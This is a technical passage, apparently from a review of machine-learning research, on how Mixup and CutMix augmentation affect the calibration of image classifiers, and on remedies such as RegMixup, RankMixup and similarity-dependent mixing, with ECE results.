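*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that mixing images, whether by blending or pasting, does little for calibration because the results are too unlike real images for what the network learns from them to transfer. It cites earlier work, including the studies by Wen and Wang. The claim fits ensembles and temperature-scaled networks better than single networks straight after training. On ImageNet, for example, Bouniot and colleagues found that Mixup cut the ECE from 4.1 to 1.8 for a ResNet-50 and from 9.0 to 5.8 for a small vision transformer.

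Mixup and CutMix soften labels by similar amounts at the same α. At α = 1, when the two images belong to different classes, the larger share of the label averages 75% in Mixup and 72% in CutMix. The CutMix average differs because the edge of the image cuts off part of many boxes, which makes the labels of small boxes harder and those of the largest boxes softer. Label softness alone should therefore affect calibration similarly in both methods, and any big difference must come from how the labels relate to the images.

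CutMix labels often split probability between two classes more evenly than the image warrants, for example when the pasted box shows only background. Nauen and colleagues found that label shares based on visible objects are close to 0 or 1 much more often than shares based on area. If a network correctly recognises the only visible object in such an image, the loss penalises it for predicting that class with near certainty.

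Basing the labels on visible objects while leaving the images unchanged improved calibration on average, along with accuracy. This is direct evidence that the labels of pasted images affect calibration. But the corrected labels are also closer to one-hot, so part of the improvement could come from a weaker penalty on confidence rather than better agreement with the image. Comparing the calibration of networks trained with correct and shuffled object outlines would separate the two explanations.

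Oh and Yun's patch model also suggests that CutMix causes underconfidence, because the network in that model is much less confident on new images than on its training images. Mixup lacks the area rule that causes this gap, but it still produces strong underconfidence at α = 1.

### Remedies

Most remedies try to keep Mixup's accuracy while lowering the network's confidence more selectively. RegMixup adds the Mixup loss to the ordinary loss on clean images. The network therefore still trains on real images with one-hot labels, and the mixtures can be stronger than usual.

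Wang and colleagues' remedy generates two sets of mixtures and uses them to recover predictions for the original images. Training can then compare these predictions with the original one-hot labels, which avoids the confidence penalty. RankMixup uses the mixing weights only to rank mixtures, so that more heavily mixed images should receive lower confidence.

Bouniot and colleagues adjust the mixing according to how similar the two images are. In one experiment, mixing only the closer half of the pairs in each batch gave better calibration than mixing only the more distant half. They also prove a theorem that the chance of a wrong label grows with the distance between the classes. The theorem is a weaker argument than the experiment because it builds on Liu and colleagues' lower bound and has the same flaw, which is that a mixture can be far from both originals and still keep the right top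 class.

Leaving out distant pairs altogether would make the training data less varied, so their method keeps every pair and changes how strongly it mixes. It draws λ from Beta(τ, τ), with

$$\tau = \tau_{\max}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar d - 1}{2\tau_{\text{std}}^2}\right),$$

where $\bar d$ is the squared distance between the two images' features divided by its average over the batch. With their default settings, $\tau_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau_{\text{std}} = 0.25$, an average pair has τ = 1. A pair with $\bar d = 0.8$ has τ = 5 and usually mixes almost evenly. A pair with $\bar d = 1.2$ has τ = 0.2, so one image usually dominates.

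The next table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling for the same ResNet-101 as before.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMixup | 1.64 → 1.27 | 6.72 → 2.66 | 10.19 → 0.84 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 2.30 → 0.93 | 9.55 → 2.39 | 7.86 → 1.52 |
| RankMixup | 2.87 → 0.70 | 11.69 → 2.12 | 13.85 → 1.48 |
| Similarity-dependent mixing | 2.20 → 0.47 | 2.23 → 1.11 | 3.04 → 1.06 |

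After scaling, similarity-dependent mixing had a lower ECE than standard training on all three datasets, so blending does not always make a network harder to calibrate. Bouniot and colleagues tuned their own method by cross-validation but ran the others with their published settings, which may have favoured their own. RegMixup was the most accurate of the four methods on all three datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, it had the second-highest ECE before scaling and the lowest after, so a ranking made before scaling can mislead anyone who plans to fit a temperature.

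Wen and colleagues propose class-adjusted Mixup for ensembles. After each epoch, the method compares accuracy with confidence for every class on held-out images, then applies Mixup in the next epoch only to classes on which the model is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, it applied Mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of epochs and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. With BatchEnsemble, the method cut the ECE from 6.4 to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.7 to 2.3 on CIFAR-100, while lowering accuracy by at most about 0.1 points.

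The ECE of deep ensembles fell less, from 6.2 to 1.9 and from 9.4 to 5.2. Both final values are still more than twice the ECE of the same ensembles without Mixup. Temperature scaling further lowered the calibration error of class-adjusted ensembles on ordinary test images, but not on corrupted ones.
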